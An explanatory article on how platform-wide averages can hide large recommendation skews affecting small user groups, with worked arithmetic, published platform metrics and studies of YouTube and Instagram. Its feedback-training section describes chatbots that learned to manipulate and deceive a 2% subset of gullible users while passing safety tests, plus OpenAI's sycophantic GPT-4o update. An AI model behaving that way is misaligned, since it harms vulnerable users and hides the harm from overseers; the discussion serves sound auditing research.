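# Detecting large recommendation skews that reach only a small share of users

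## How an average can hide what a small group is shown

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that chooses which items each user of a service sees and in what order. Recommenders fill the home page of YouTube and the main feeds of TikTok, Instagram and Facebook. Two people who open the same app at the same time get different videos, because the software ranks the available videos separately for each of them, based largely on what that person watched, clicked or skipped before. This produces billions of different feeds, and nobody inside or outside the company reads them all. To find out what a recommender does in practice, researchers, regulators and the companies themselves carry out audits, which are systematic checks of its outputs.

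Most audits pick a category of content, such as videos of street fights or posts that favour one political party, and count how often it appears in users' feeds. A user's exposure rate is the share of items in their feed that belong to the category. Someone who gets 200 videos in a day, two of them street fights, has an exposure rate of 1%.

Exposure to a category of material can be summarised in one number for the whole platform, such as the mean exposure rate over all users or the share of all views that go to the category. This number measures how common the material is and is easy to follow from one quarter to the next, but it doesn't show who gets the material. A platform can have an unremarkable mean while a few per cent of its users, or far fewer, get feeds that are very different from everyone else's.

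A skew is a gap between what a user or group sees and what a stated comparison would show. The comparison might be other people's feeds, or the same person's feed with the ranking switched off. The two comparisons can give different results, so an auditor has to state which one they used.

### Two platforms with the same mean

Imagine two platforms, A and B, each with a million users who see 200 items a day. The category is street fights.

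| Platform and group | Users | Exposure rate | Street fights per user per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, everyone | 1,000,000 | 1% | 2 |
| B, small group | 10,000 | 60% | 120 |
| B, everyone else | 990,000 | 0.4% | 0.8 |

The mean on B is 0.01 × 60% + 0.99 × 0.4% = 0.996%, or about 1%. Users of A see 2,000,000 street fights a day in total, and users of B see almost as many, 1,992,000. But on B, 1,200,000 of those go to the same 10,000 people.

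Labelling more views does not help. If an auditor draws 100,000 views at random from each platform and has reviewers label every one, they will find about 1,000 street fights on A and about 996 on B. Chance alone moves such counts by about 30 in either direction, and the gap of four comes from the round numbers in the example. The platforms differ in how many of the fights landed in the same feed, which the labelled views don't show unless they are grouped by viewer. With that grouping, an auditor can tell the platforms apart at once, for instance by counting the users with an exposure rate above 30%, of whom there are none on A and 10,000 on B.

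### Dilution, cancellation and weighting

Dilution is the simplest way for a skew to disappear from an average. If a group makes up a share p of all users and its exposure rate rises by d percentage points, the mean rises by p × d points. When p is tiny, the mean barely changes even if d is large.

Platform B is not a pure case of this. If the other 99% of its users had stayed at 1%, as on A, the mean would have been 1.59%, and an analyst comparing it with last month's 1% would probably have asked why. If the group were only 0.1% of users, still at 60%, and everyone else were at 1%, the mean would be 1.06%. On a platform with a billion users, that group is a million people, but it raises the mean by only about 0.06 percentage points, which may well be less than the usual variation between quarters.

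The mean of B stays at 1% partly because of a second mechanism, cancellation. Compared with A, the small group on B is up by 59 points and everyone else is down by 0.6, and the two nearly balance. A more common category gives a clearer example. Suppose posts favouring one party make up 10% of every feed, and a change to the ranking raises this to 15% for one group of users and lowers it to 5% for another group of the same size. The mean stays at exactly 10%. Groups of different sizes can also cancel out if the product of size and shift is the same for both. For example, a 20-point rise for 2% of users offsets a one-point fall for 40% of users. Since an exposure rate cannot fall below zero, large opposite shifts of equal size are possible only for fairly common material like political posts. For rare material, dilution is the more likely problem.

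Effects can cancel out in experiments too. If a company switches its ranking off for a random half of its users and compares the halves, it gets a pooled effect, which is one estimate for everybody together. This effect would be zero if the ranking changed nothing, but also if it added 5 points for some people and took 5 away from as many others. Such variation in effects between users or groups is called heterogeneity.

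Weighting is less obvious because it doesn't change anybody's feed. A mean over users counts each person once, while a share of views counts each person once per view. If the 10,000 people in platform B's small group are light users who see 20 items a day, while everyone else still sees 200, street fights make up 0.46% of all views. If the same 10,000 people are heavy users who see 1,000 items a day, the share is 3.3%. The mean over users is 1% in both cases.

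In general, if n is the number of items a user sees and e is that user's exposure rate, then

share of views = mean of e + covariance(n, e) / mean of n.

The covariance is negative when people with high exposure rates use the platform less than others do, which makes the share of views lower than the mean over users. Both figures are valid, but they measure different things, and anyone worried about newcomers or occasional users should be wary of the share of views.

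The definition of a view can also change a category's share of views. *Your YouTube views are about to go up, but there's a catch* (McNeal, 2026) reports that a public view on an ordinary YouTube video required at least 30 seconds of watching until August 2026, and that since 24 August the counter goes up as soon as the video starts. If someone starts 100 videos, five of them street fights, and abandons 50 within seconds, including four of the fights, then fights make up 5% of their views under the new rule and 2% under the old one. The change applies to YouTube's public counters and may not apply to its safety statistics, but an auditor comparing two shares of views should check that both count views the same way.

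### Amplification

An exposure rate alone doesn't show how the recommender changed a feed. To measure that, an auditor needs a baseline feed, usually a chronological one, which lists the newest posts from the accounts a person follows. Amplification is the exposure rate in the ranked feed divided by the exposure rate in the baseline feed, minus one. If a category fills 1% of the chronological feed and 1.5% of the ranked feed, amplification is 1.5/1 − 1 = 0.5, or 50%. Zero means the ranking didn't change the category's share, and a negative value means the ranking reduced it.

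Suppose a chronological feed on platform B would give every user 1% street fights. Amplification is then 60/1 − 1 = 59, or 5,900%, for the small group and −60% for everyone else. The platform's means give 0.996/1 − 1, or −0.4%. An auditor who saw only the −0.4% would conclude that the recommender on B neither amplifies nor reduces street fights. This is correct in a sense, since the total barely changes, but the share of street fights changes substantially in every user's feed.

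Amplification is undefined when the baseline is zero, which happens often with rare categories. Average amplification also depends on whether it is calculated for each user and then averaged, or calculated from average exposure rates. If one user goes from 1% to 3% and another goes from 20% to 18%, their individual amplifications are 200% and −10%, with a mean of 95%. Averaging the exposure rates first gives 10.5% for both feeds, so amplification is zero. Anyone who reports an average amplification has to say which method they used.

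A skew can also exist without amplification. If the 10,000 people on B all follow accounts that post little except street fights, their chronological feeds may already be at 60%, in which case the recommender has amplified nothing for them. Their feeds are still just as skewed compared with other users' feeds.

### The figures that companies publish

The best-known safety statistics from the large platforms are aggregate figures. YouTube's is the violative view rate, an estimate of the percentage of views that go to videos that break its rules, excluding spam. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, the company samples views, sends the videos to reviewers and adds up their decisions, as in the example with 100,000 views. The estimate fell from 0.63–0.72% in the last quarter of 2017 to 0.08–0.09% in the last quarter of 2024. Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025*, published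 in December 2025, puts the rate at around 0.1%.

Meta publishes estimates of prevalence, the share of content views that land on a given kind of prohibited material. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives 0.07–0.08% for adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. For violent and graphic content, the figures are 0.20–0.21% on Facebook and 0.14–0.15% on Instagram, both up by about 0.05 percentage points since the end of 2025. Meta attributes that rise to real-world events. The rise could reflect a slight increase in everyone's feed or, if people all view about the same amount, an increase of 50 percentage points for one user in a thousand.

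TikTok's removal figures use another weighting: they count each upload once, so a video that nobody watched counts as much as one with ten million views. According to allAfrica's news story *Kenya* (2026), the company removed about 188.3 million of the more than 42.2 billion videos published in the second quarter of 2026, or about 0.4%.

Google prefers counting views to measuring how quickly videos are removed, and its argument is a good one. It points out that two videos may both come down within 24 hours, one after 100 views and the other after a million, yet count equally in a removal rate. But the violative view rate has a similar limitation, because it doesn't show how views are distributed among people. A million views count the same whether a million people had one view each or ten thousand people had a hundred each.

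YouTube Shorts, YouTube's short-video format, averages more than 200 billion views a day, according to *Measuring Risk II* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026). If the 0.1% rate holds for Shorts, about 200 million of those views go to violating videos. If those views were spread evenly over two billion people, each person would see one such video every ten days. The same total could also come from two million people seeing a hundred each a day. The second case is extreme and there is no evidence for it, but nobody could rule it out from the published rate.

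The overall rate does limit how large such a group can be. If 0.1% of all views are of violating videos, then people whose viewing is at least half violating videos can account for at most 0.2% of all views, because a larger share would by itself push the total above 0.1%. For people whose viewing is at least 10% violating videos, the limit is 1% of all views. Converting these limits to shares of users requires knowing how much these people watch. If they watch a tenth as much as everyone else, the first limit is about 2% of users rather than 0.2%.

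The violative view rate is a poor guide to what a recommender does for two further reasons. It covers all views on YouTube, whether people reached the video through a recommendation, a search or a link from a friend. It also changes when YouTube's rules change. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, a log of revisions to its statistics, records a slight increase after the company tightened its online gambling policy in early 2025.

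Even a perfectly accurate estimate of the mean on platform B would be 1%, so the problem does not come from faulty statistics. Google cites an assessment by the MIT statistician Arnold Barnett, who found the method "thoroughly sensible and statistically sound". Barnett (2021) discloses in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* that Google commissioned and paid for the work, but there is no need to doubt his verdict.

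The companies could publish more than this. Chapman and Steinberg, of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre on technology policy, compared the public risk assessments of YouTube and Snap with internal documents that came out in American lawsuits. A YouTube strategy document from 2019 gives an average of 88 minutes of viewing a day for US teenagers. It also says that about 10% of people aged 13 to 24 watched for more than two hours a day, and that 7% of teenagers watched after midnight on school nights. These figures cover viewing time, and counting the users above some rate of exposure to particular content would also require a label for every video they saw. But they show that YouTube was already looking at how viewing varied among its users in 2019. Chapman and Steinberg want public assessments to include distributions and outliers along with averages.

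### A skew is not yet a harm

Someone whose feed is 60% chess videos has a skewed feed by every definition above. Amplification may also be huge if the recommender detected an interest in chess before the person had followed any chess channels. Most people would still say the system is working as intended. Showing that a skew is harmful requires separate evidence about the material and its effects on people who see a lot of it.

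A platform's rules are also an unreliable guide, because the harm may lie in repetition. Chapman and Steinberg describe a YouTube safeguard that limits repeated recommendations of videos that compare physical features or idealise certain body types. A single video of this kind can be within the rules, and a feed made up of such permitted videos would add nothing to the violative view rate, even if every user had it. Google acknowledges that "more nuanced harms" need more than removals.

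Whether platform B is worse than platform A depends on how harm grows with the number of videos a person sees. If each street fight video does the same small amount of harm, the two platforms are about equally bad, because the total number of views is about the same. If harm begins only after dozens of videos a day, B has 10,000 people at risk and A has none. If one video is enough, as it might be with a convincing scam or a false election date, A is worse, because about 87% of its users see at least one on a given day, compared with about 55% of B's. These percentages assume that the items fall at random within each group's feeds.

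## Why a recommender may treat a small group differently

A recommender can give 1% of its users a feed like the one on platform B without anyone programming it to. This can happen because some users reward bad content, because the majority dominates the training data, or because a user's tastes and the system's guesses reinforce each other. An operator could also do it on purpose. These causes leave different traces, so an auditor who looks for only one can easily miss the others.

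### Training on feedback

Recommenders learn from what users do. If people watch a video to the end or give it a thumbs up, the system becomes more likely to show similar videos to similar people. This works as long as good feedback means good content. But suppose a few users give good feedback to content that is false or bad for them. If the system treated everyone alike, showing that content would lead to worse feedback from everyone else. If it can tell those few users apart, it can show the content only to them and get good feedback from both groups.

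The best demonstration comes from chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been through safety training. In most of the experiments, another copy of the same model simulated the users, rating each reply from 1 to 10 as a given person would. The researchers counted the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They then retrained the chatbot to produce more replies like the first group and fewer like the second, using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only single replies marked good or bad. They repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

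The simulated users talked about problems such as gambling or drinking, tried to book tickets through a tool that always failed, asked whether to try something risky, or raised political questions. When all of them gave exploitable feedback, the chatbot began to behave harmfully within a few rounds. It encouraged users to gamble and steal, and told others that their failed bookings had gone through.

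In a further experiment, Williams and colleagues made only some users exploitable. In the conversations about personal problems, these "gameable" users gave high ratings when the chatbot endorsed a harmful wish, while the others gave sensible feedback. Each user came with a short profile, and the profiles of gameable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

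Selection probably helps explain how 2% of users can shape the training this much. The positive examples are the top sixteenth of conversations, or 6.25%. If gameable users gave the highest ratings of all, and the selection ran over everyone together, their 2% of conversations would make up nearly a third of the positive examples.

Real feedback could be just as concentrated. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart (a "Love" reaction) on about 0.1% of its messages. As an invented example, suppose 1% of messages go to people who put a heart on 5% of the messages they get, and the rest go to people who do so for 0.05%. The overall rate is then about 0.1%, and the small group supplies half of all the hearts. So even with an average rate of 0.1%, the training signal could come largely from very few people.

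The chatbot also needs some way to recognise the group. Williams and colleagues worried that a profile hinting at gullibility made this too easy, so they tried other cues, with half of the users now gameable. In one version, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest, and the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. In another, both groups opened the conversation identically, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by what they said later. There, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

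These versions are weaker evidence about very small groups. Let q be the probability that a user is gameable, given everything the system has on them. If a harmful reply gains g rating points with a gameable user and loses l points with anyone else, it raises the expected rating only when

q × g > (1 − q) × l.

If gains and losses are equal, q has to be above 50%. When half of all users are gameable, a cue that is only slightly more common among them is enough, but when 2% are, the cue has to be more than 49 times as common among them as among everyone else. The researchers wrote the profiles in the 2% experiment and probably made them that informative. A recommender often has months of viewing history for each person, which may well contain equally informative cues.

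Standard safety tests mostly missed the problem. Williams and colleagues ran two tests for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and one for toxic language. Training often left the scores unchanged even when all users had been gameable. When only 2% were gameable, the scores did not differ from the original model's, as expected, since the test questions contain nothing that marks the user as a member of the group. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Another language model, asked to judge conversations like those used in training, could spot open encouragement of harmful acts but often missed subtler steering. Only a developer could run this check on the actual training conversations, because no one else has them.

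It is uncertain how much of this carries over to recommenders. The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that some details were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that never works. They found similar harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, but the largest of these has 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They argue for a link because recommenders learn in the same way, by repeated deployment and retraining or from simulated users, and under similar pressure to maximise satisfaction. They do not discuss the fact that a recommender picks from existing items, so it cannot write a lie to suit one person. This may not restrict it much on a platform with billions of videos, where some will appeal to almost any weakness.

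Later evidence comes from real users. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after adding a training reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days and thinks the feedback reward probably contributed. Automated evaluations had generally looked good, as had the aggregate results of a trial with a small number of users. The case is evidence that user feedback can reward bad replies in a live product and that averages can fail to reveal the problem. It isn't evidence that the model targeted particular users, because OpenAI describes a general change in behaviour.

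Han and colleagues trained a model partly on predicted Love reactions. The version that gave these predictions the most weight got 28% more Love reactions from real users, but scored worse on helpfulness and safety. Heavy training on the predictions also produced sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!". *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of training chatbots in production, gives a reason why such rewards might become tied to particular groups. The ratio of positive to negative feedback varied a lot between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model trained to predict feedback could do well by recognising the type of conversation and ignoring the quality of the reply. The team did not train directly on these predictions and used them only to help rank candidate replies.

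Developers are unlikely to give up on user feedback, because it contains real information. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) found that models fixed specific faults in their answers much more often with the user's feedback, and that language-model judges often preferred the unfixed answer. None of these later studies set out to test whether a system singles out a small group of real users, so the evidence for the 2% result still comes from simulation.

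In a recommender, the targeted group would often see content that independent reviewers rate badly, even though the group's own clicks and ratings look healthy. Complaints and satisfaction scores are therefore poor ways to detect this kind of targeting. Two accounts that differ only in the cue would get different feeds, but an auditor may never think to vary the cue if it is as arbitrary as a favourite colour.

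### Data dominated by the majority

Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from the behaviour of people with similar records. When someone has rare tastes, the system has few similar people to learn from and tends to fall back on popular items, which is known as popularity bias.

Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, examined which users popularity bias affects most. They used about a million film ratings by 6,040 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, and counted the top 20% of films by popularity as popular. They put the fifth of users with the smallest share of popular films in their ratings in a niche group, the fifth with the largest share in a blockbuster group, and everyone else in a diverse group. More than half of the films that niche users rated were outside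 the top 20%.

To compare the groups, the researchers defined a film's popularity as the share of all users who had rated it. They averaged this over each user's films and then over the users in a group, which gives the group average popularity, or GAP. They did the same for the films that each algorithm recommended, and calculated

ΔGAP = (GAP of recommendations − GAP of rated films) / GAP of rated films.

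If niche users have rated films with an average popularity of 10% and get recommendations averaging 30% popularity, their ΔGAP is 2. If those averages are 25% and 30% for blockbuster users, their ΔGAP is 0.2. Niche users had the largest ΔGAP under every algorithm that Abdollahpouri and colleagues tested.

That result is partly arithmetic. Even a system that gave everybody the same list would produce the largest ΔGAP for niche users, because their own films are the least popular to begin with. But the result still fairly describes what goes wrong, since most of the algorithms pulled everyone towards popular films, and this moved recommendations furthest from the tastes of niche users. A niche user's feed can therefore look normal beside other people's, and the skew appears only when the feed is compared with that user's own history. An auditor who searches for unusual feeds would immediately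 find the small group on platform B but would miss these users.

In *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (2021), Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson, one of whom worked at Microsoft, measured how useful recommendations were to different people. Using the same film ratings and the listening records of about 359,000 users of Last.fm, a music service, they hid a fifth of each test user's items and scored how well a standard algorithm recovered them. On their main measure of quality, men got better recommendations than women in both datasets, and quality declined with age. The gap between men and women was less robust, reaching statistical significance in only one of four comparisons on two other measures. Last.fm users from countries with many users in the data got better recommendations than those from countries with few, but grouping countries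 by wealth showed no such trend. The researchers note that reporting a mean over all users, as is usual, lets majority groups dominate the result.

The strongest predictor of recommendation quality was how much a person had used the service, followed by how popular their favourite items were. Younger people and men used Last.fm more, which may explain part of the gaps by age and gender. An auditor can correct for this by comparing only people with equally long records. But Neophytou and colleagues point out that poor recommendations may also drive people away, in which case the correction would remove some of the harm the auditor is trying to measure. It seems safer to report the gap both with and without the correction.

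On MovieLens, people with mainstream tastes got better recommendations, but on Last.fm, people with very unusual tastes also got good ones. This is perhaps because listeners return to the same artists, so the algorithm could score well by suggesting those artists again.

A group's size can affect its recommendations even when the system does not favor popular items and is designed only to give each person what they want. Haupt (2025), in *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, models a recommender that serves two types of people, a majority and a minority, and has only a noisy measurement of each person's type. It shows each person whatever they are more likely to want, given the measurement. When the measurement is imprecise, the best guess is that the person belongs to the majority, because most people do.

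The table applies Haupt's formula for normally distributed errors to minorities of two sizes. The error is the standard deviation of the measurement divided by the distance between the two types.

| Error | Members of a 10% minority who get what they want | Members of a 2% minority who get what they want |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 84% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 17% |
| 1.0 | 4% | under 0.1% |

At least 98% of the majority get what they want in every row. With an error of 0.5 and a 2% minority, the recommender is right for about 98% of all users but wrong for five out of six people in the minority.

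Other kinds of error can make minority content more common. Haupt proves that the share of recommendations that go to minority content can be anything from zero to twice the minority's share of users. He also states that this share never exceeds the minority's share of users when errors are symmetric between the types, but this fails for a simple yes-or-no measurement. If 10% of users are in the minority and the measurement is right 95% of the time for both types, the recommender shows minority content to 9.5% of all users correctly and to another 4.5% by mistake, or 14%. So an auditor can't assume that noise makes minority content rarer, and should check whether the right people are getting it.

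*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models how majority users could help a recommender better serve a minority whose preferences are hard to learn, by deliberately giving high ratings to an item the minority likes.

### Feedback loops

Popularity bias can occur even if everyone's tastes stay the same. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues at Harvard and Facebook, 2021) examines what happens when tastes change in response to recommendations. In its model, the system gives each item a score s for each user and predicts that the user will like it with probability 1/(1 + e^−s). It then picks items at random, with chances proportional to e^(βs), so a larger β makes it favor high-scoring items more strongly.

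The key assumption is that recommendations strengthen whatever leaning a person already has. For an item with a score of 0.5, the system predicts a 62% chance of a like, but the true chance is 79% for a user of medium sensitivity (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1). The system gets more likes than it predicted, raises its scores for such items and shows more of them, which strengthens the leaning again. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, if the items are varied enough, this process has only one resting point, a user with no leanings. They also prove that this point is unstable, so anyone who starts with a slight leaning moves further and further from it.

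The researchers also used the model to simulate rare content. In these simulations, one type of content made up between 0.1% and 1% of 100,000 items, and users started out leaning towards it. Their chance of being shown this content kept rising in every case. Ordinary items that resembled it led users to it, much as borderline videos might lead someone to worse ones.

A simplified calculation helps to explain why rarity offers so little protection. If a category makes up a share c of all items, and its items score d points above the rest for some user, its expected share of that user's recommendations is

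c × e^(βd) / (c × e^(βd) + 1 − c).

With β = 1, the category fills half the feed once its lead reaches 4.6 points if c is 1%, or 6.9 points if c is 0.1%. Deleting nine tenths of the category's material raises the necessary lead by only 2.3 points. In a model where the lead keeps growing, the deletion mostly delays when the category fills half the feed.

All of this assumes that people's tastes drift in this way, which may not be true. Kalimeris and colleagues ran an experiment on Facebook's video recommender with users for whom videos that probably contained borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed, averaged more than 25% of what they saw over a week. The researchers multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for about 37,000 users and left the scores unchanged for another 37,000. Over three weeks, the treated users saw progressively less of this material, and their likes, comments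 and other interactions rose by up to 2%. So the recommender had been giving these people more borderline material than was good even for engagement. But the experiment doesn't show how they got above 25%, and a loop is only one possible explanation.

In a feedback loop, a user's exposure rate climbs from week to week, borderline items arrive before more extreme ones, and the gap between the ranked feed and a chronological feed widens. With only a single day's data, researchers cannot distinguish a loop from a taste the person has had for years. Automated accounts that click on whatever they are offered may exaggerate the effect, since real people often turn recommendations down. This problem is related to what researchers call the amplification paradox.

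### Deliberate steering

A platform's operator could also pick a group and change its feed on purpose. In *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out*, an article for The New Republic, Harvard law professor Zittrain (2014) calls this digital gerrymandering when a company does it to serve its own ideological agenda. He starts from an experiment on the day of the 2010 congressional elections, in which Facebook showed tens of millions of American users a reminder to vote, with photos of friends who said they had already voted. These users were 0.39% more likely to vote than a control group. The researchers estimated that the reminder produced 60,000 votes directly and another 340,000 through its effect on friends.

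Facebook did not choose the recipients by their politics, but Zittrain asks what would happen in a close election if it sent the reminder only to people whose likes suggested that they supported its chief executive's preferred candidate. Each reminder would be true and harmless, so someone reviewing the content would find nothing wrong. Those who got no reminder would have the best reason to complain, but they might never learn that it existed. Zittrain writes that personalised feeds "have no baseline", and he contrasts the selective reminder with Google's protest against a copyright bill in January 2012, when every visitor to its home page could see that the logo was blacked out.

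Zittrain's scenario is hypothetical, and there is no established case of a large platform secretly steering the feeds of a chosen group to swing an election. The nearest documented case concerns Facebook's own reputation. *Inside Facebook’s Push to Defend Its Image* (Mac and Frenkel, 2021), in the New York Times, reported that Mark Zuckerberg had approved Project Amplify, a plan to show positive stories about the company in users' News Feeds. Fox Business' *Facebook using news feed to showcase positive stories about itself* reported that the company tested it in three American cities. A Facebook spokesman, quoted by Verdict, denied that the meeting where the project supposedly began had taken place, and described a small test of a clearly labelled information unit. Both accounts agree that Facebook placed its own material in the feeds of people in three chosen cities, which shows that a platform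 can do this. However, the posts were labelled and had no reported connection with an election.

Someone other than the operator could also cause a skew. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that a single ordinary user could change how a feedback-trained language model answered everyone else, using only prompts and votes on its responses. Recommenders that learn from votes and clicks might be vulnerable to similar manipulation, though the researchers did not test any.

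If an operator were steering recommendations, the skew would probably begin on a particular date and follow a trait such as inferred party. It could also continue when the group ignored the items, whereas a recommender trained on clicks would soon stop showing a voting reminder that nobody clicked. But if one party's supporters click on voting reminders more often, a recommender trained on clicks will send them more without anyone planning it, so a gap between parties does not prove intent. To tell whether a gap was planned, an auditor would need the company's ranking rules and its records of who changed them and when.

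## Skews found on real platforms

On YouTube, Instagram and TikTok, researchers have found groups of users who see far more of some kinds of content than other people do. The researchers can rarely tell whether user feedback, a loop or something else is responsible. The groups range from under 1% of a study's participants to nearly half, in a study that deliberately recruited such users. Group size matters to an auditor because smaller groups are harder to detect in averages. It also matters whether a study measured what people watched or what the recommender offered them, because people can watch things that no recommender suggested.

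### Political videos on YouTube

The most detailed figures for YouTube come from 2020. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, paid 1,181 American adults to install a browser extension between July and December of that year. The extension logged the pages they visited and saved a copy of each YouTube video page they opened, including its 18 or so recommendations. The survey company YouGov recruited the participants, including extra heavy YouTube users and extra people who had expressed strong resentment towards women or black Americans in a 2018 survey. The researchers weighted the results to resemble the adult population.

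The researchers used lists by academics, journalists and campaign groups to identify 290 extremist channels, such as David Duke's, and 322 "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised. The alternative list is broad. It includes Joe Rogan's channel, which accounted for 21.8% of the time participants spent on alternative channels, so anyone who thinks his show doesn't belong there has reason to be cautious about the figures for that category.

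Extremist channels made up 0.5% of the videos participants watched, and 94% of participants watched no videos from these channels. But 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on them. Alternative channels made up 3.0% of the videos watched, and 1.7% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on those channels.

These figures measure how unevenly people watched the material, but not how much of the heaviest viewers' own viewing it made up. View counts allow a rough estimate of that share. When Chen and colleagues counted videos instead of minutes, 1.1% of participants accounted for 80% of views of extremist channels. Those channels received 0.5% of all views, so this group's extremist views were 0.8 × 0.5% = 0.4% of everything the sample watched. If the group watched as many videos per person as the average participant, extremist channels made up 0.4/1.1, or about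 36%, of their viewing. If they watched three times as many, the share was about 12%. For everyone else, it was about 0.1%.

The heaviest viewers were 0.6% of a sample of 1,181, or about seven people, so a few more or fewer of them could have changed the result a lot. Strong concentration also seems to be normal for content that most people don't care about. In the same data, 3.8% of participants accounted for 80% of the views of mainstream news channels. Finding that a few people do most of the watching is therefore not enough to show a fault in the recommender.

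Recommendations were also skewed, but less than viewing was. The 6% of participants who subscribed to at least one alternative channel received 53.1% of all recommendations to such channels. That is about 18 times as many per person as other participants received, though part of the gap may arise because people who open more video pages see more recommendations of every kind. These subscribers also accounted for 92.9% of the views of alternative channels. For extremist channels, subscribers were 3% of participants, received 44.7% of the recommendations and accounted for 84.7% of the views. So for each type of channel, about half of the recommendations went to people who subscribed to no such channel, and they accounted for a small share of the views.

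In about half of cases, the page that a participant had open just before an alternative or extremist video was outside YouTube, for example on another social media site. Beside extremist videos, however, 54.3% of the recommendations led to extremist or alternative channels, as did 50.3% of those beside videos from alternative channels. Such recommendations were very rare beside videos from mainstream news channels and all other channels.

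Chen and colleagues also counted "rabbit holes", a popular name for recommendations leading people to more and more extreme material. They counted a case only if a participant followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel and subscribed to no channel of that type. This happened in 0.01% of video visits but to 3.0% of participants, or 1.0% if only moves to extremist channels count. The definition leaves out anyone who had already subscribed because of an earlier recommendation, and the researchers describe their result as a lower bound.

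These findings describe an earlier period, after YouTube's changes of 2019 but before Shorts launched in the United States. The company said those changes had halved the watch time that borderline content got from recommendations, and the researchers concede that susceptible people may have been radicalised before those changes. The data cover viewing in two web browsers but not in YouTube's phone app.

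During the same autumn, Bisbee, Brown and colleagues tested what YouTube recommended when people could not choose what to click (*Election Fraud, YouTube, and Public Perception of the Legitimacy of President Biden*, 2022). They recruited 361 American YouTube users through Facebook advertisements. Each participant logged in to their own account, started from a randomly assigned video and clicked through 20 recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the second in the list. A browser extension recorded about 410 recommendations per person. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how worried they were about fraudulent ballots in the presidential election.

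The least worried people got about 4 videos on election fraud (0.9% of their recommendations), and the most worried got about 12 (2.9%). These are expected values at the two ends of the scale, so the 12 does not describe a group of any particular size. They also include every video on the topic, whatever position it takes. When the researchers labelled videos by hand, they found that people at every level of worry got more videos refuting Donald Trump's false claims than endorsing them, although the most worried got relatively more that endorsed them. YouTube had removed thousands of channels by then, so the labels may miss some of the worst videos.

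Most participants were Democrats, and Bisbee and colleagues think the gap would probably be larger in a sample with more Trump supporters. That is plausible, but the study can't confirm it. Because the clicks were fixed, sceptics can't have got more of these videos by clicking on them during the test, though their existing subscriptions may have contributed. Among participants who had shared their viewing history, the gap persisted when the researchers controlled for it.

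### Body image and eating disorders

In October 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta study of Instagram (also published by Deccan Chronicle as *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*). During the 2023–24 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers whether they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Its researchers then manually reviewed a sample of what these teenagers saw over three months. They looked for "eating disorder adjacent" posts, which include prominent displays of certain body parts, explicit judgements about body types and material on disordered eating. These posts made up 10.5% of the content seen by the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies, and 3.3% of the content seen by the other 926.

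If every teenager counts equally, the pooled exposure rate is

(223 × 10.5% + 926 × 3.3%) / 1,149 = 4.7%.

The group makes up 19% of the sample, enough to raise the average by 1.4 percentage points. If the group had included only 1% of teenagers, with the same gap, the average would have been about 3.4%, and nobody would have suspected a skew from it.

The group's average could hide a further skew. It would be 10.5% if all 223 teenagers had that exposure rate, but also if a tenth of them were at 75% and the rest were at 3.3%, like everyone outside the group. In the second case, this material would dominate the feeds of about 22 teenagers, and most of the group that Meta identified would have ordinary feeds.

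The gap extended beyond posts about bodies. Posts that Meta classes as mature themes, risky behaviour, harm and cruelty, or suffering made up 27% of what the group saw and 13.6% of what the others saw. Meta's existing screening tools missed 98.5% of the sensitive content in the study because the company had designed them to catch violations, and Instagram doesn't ban most of this material. For the same reason, the skew would hardly affect Meta's published prevalence figures.

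Meta's researchers wrote that they could not establish the causal direction, because teenagers who felt bad about themselves might have been seeking the material out. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan who reviewed the study for Reuters, called its methods robust and said the study supports the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content. The gap is consistent with that idea, but it would also be expected if these teenagers followed more accounts of this kind.

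Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the study showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences and improving its products. He added that Meta had halved the amount of age-restricted content shown to teenagers since July 2025. If that cut applied evenly to the posts in the study, the rates would fall to about 5.3% and 1.7%, but the vulnerable group would still see three times as much as the others.

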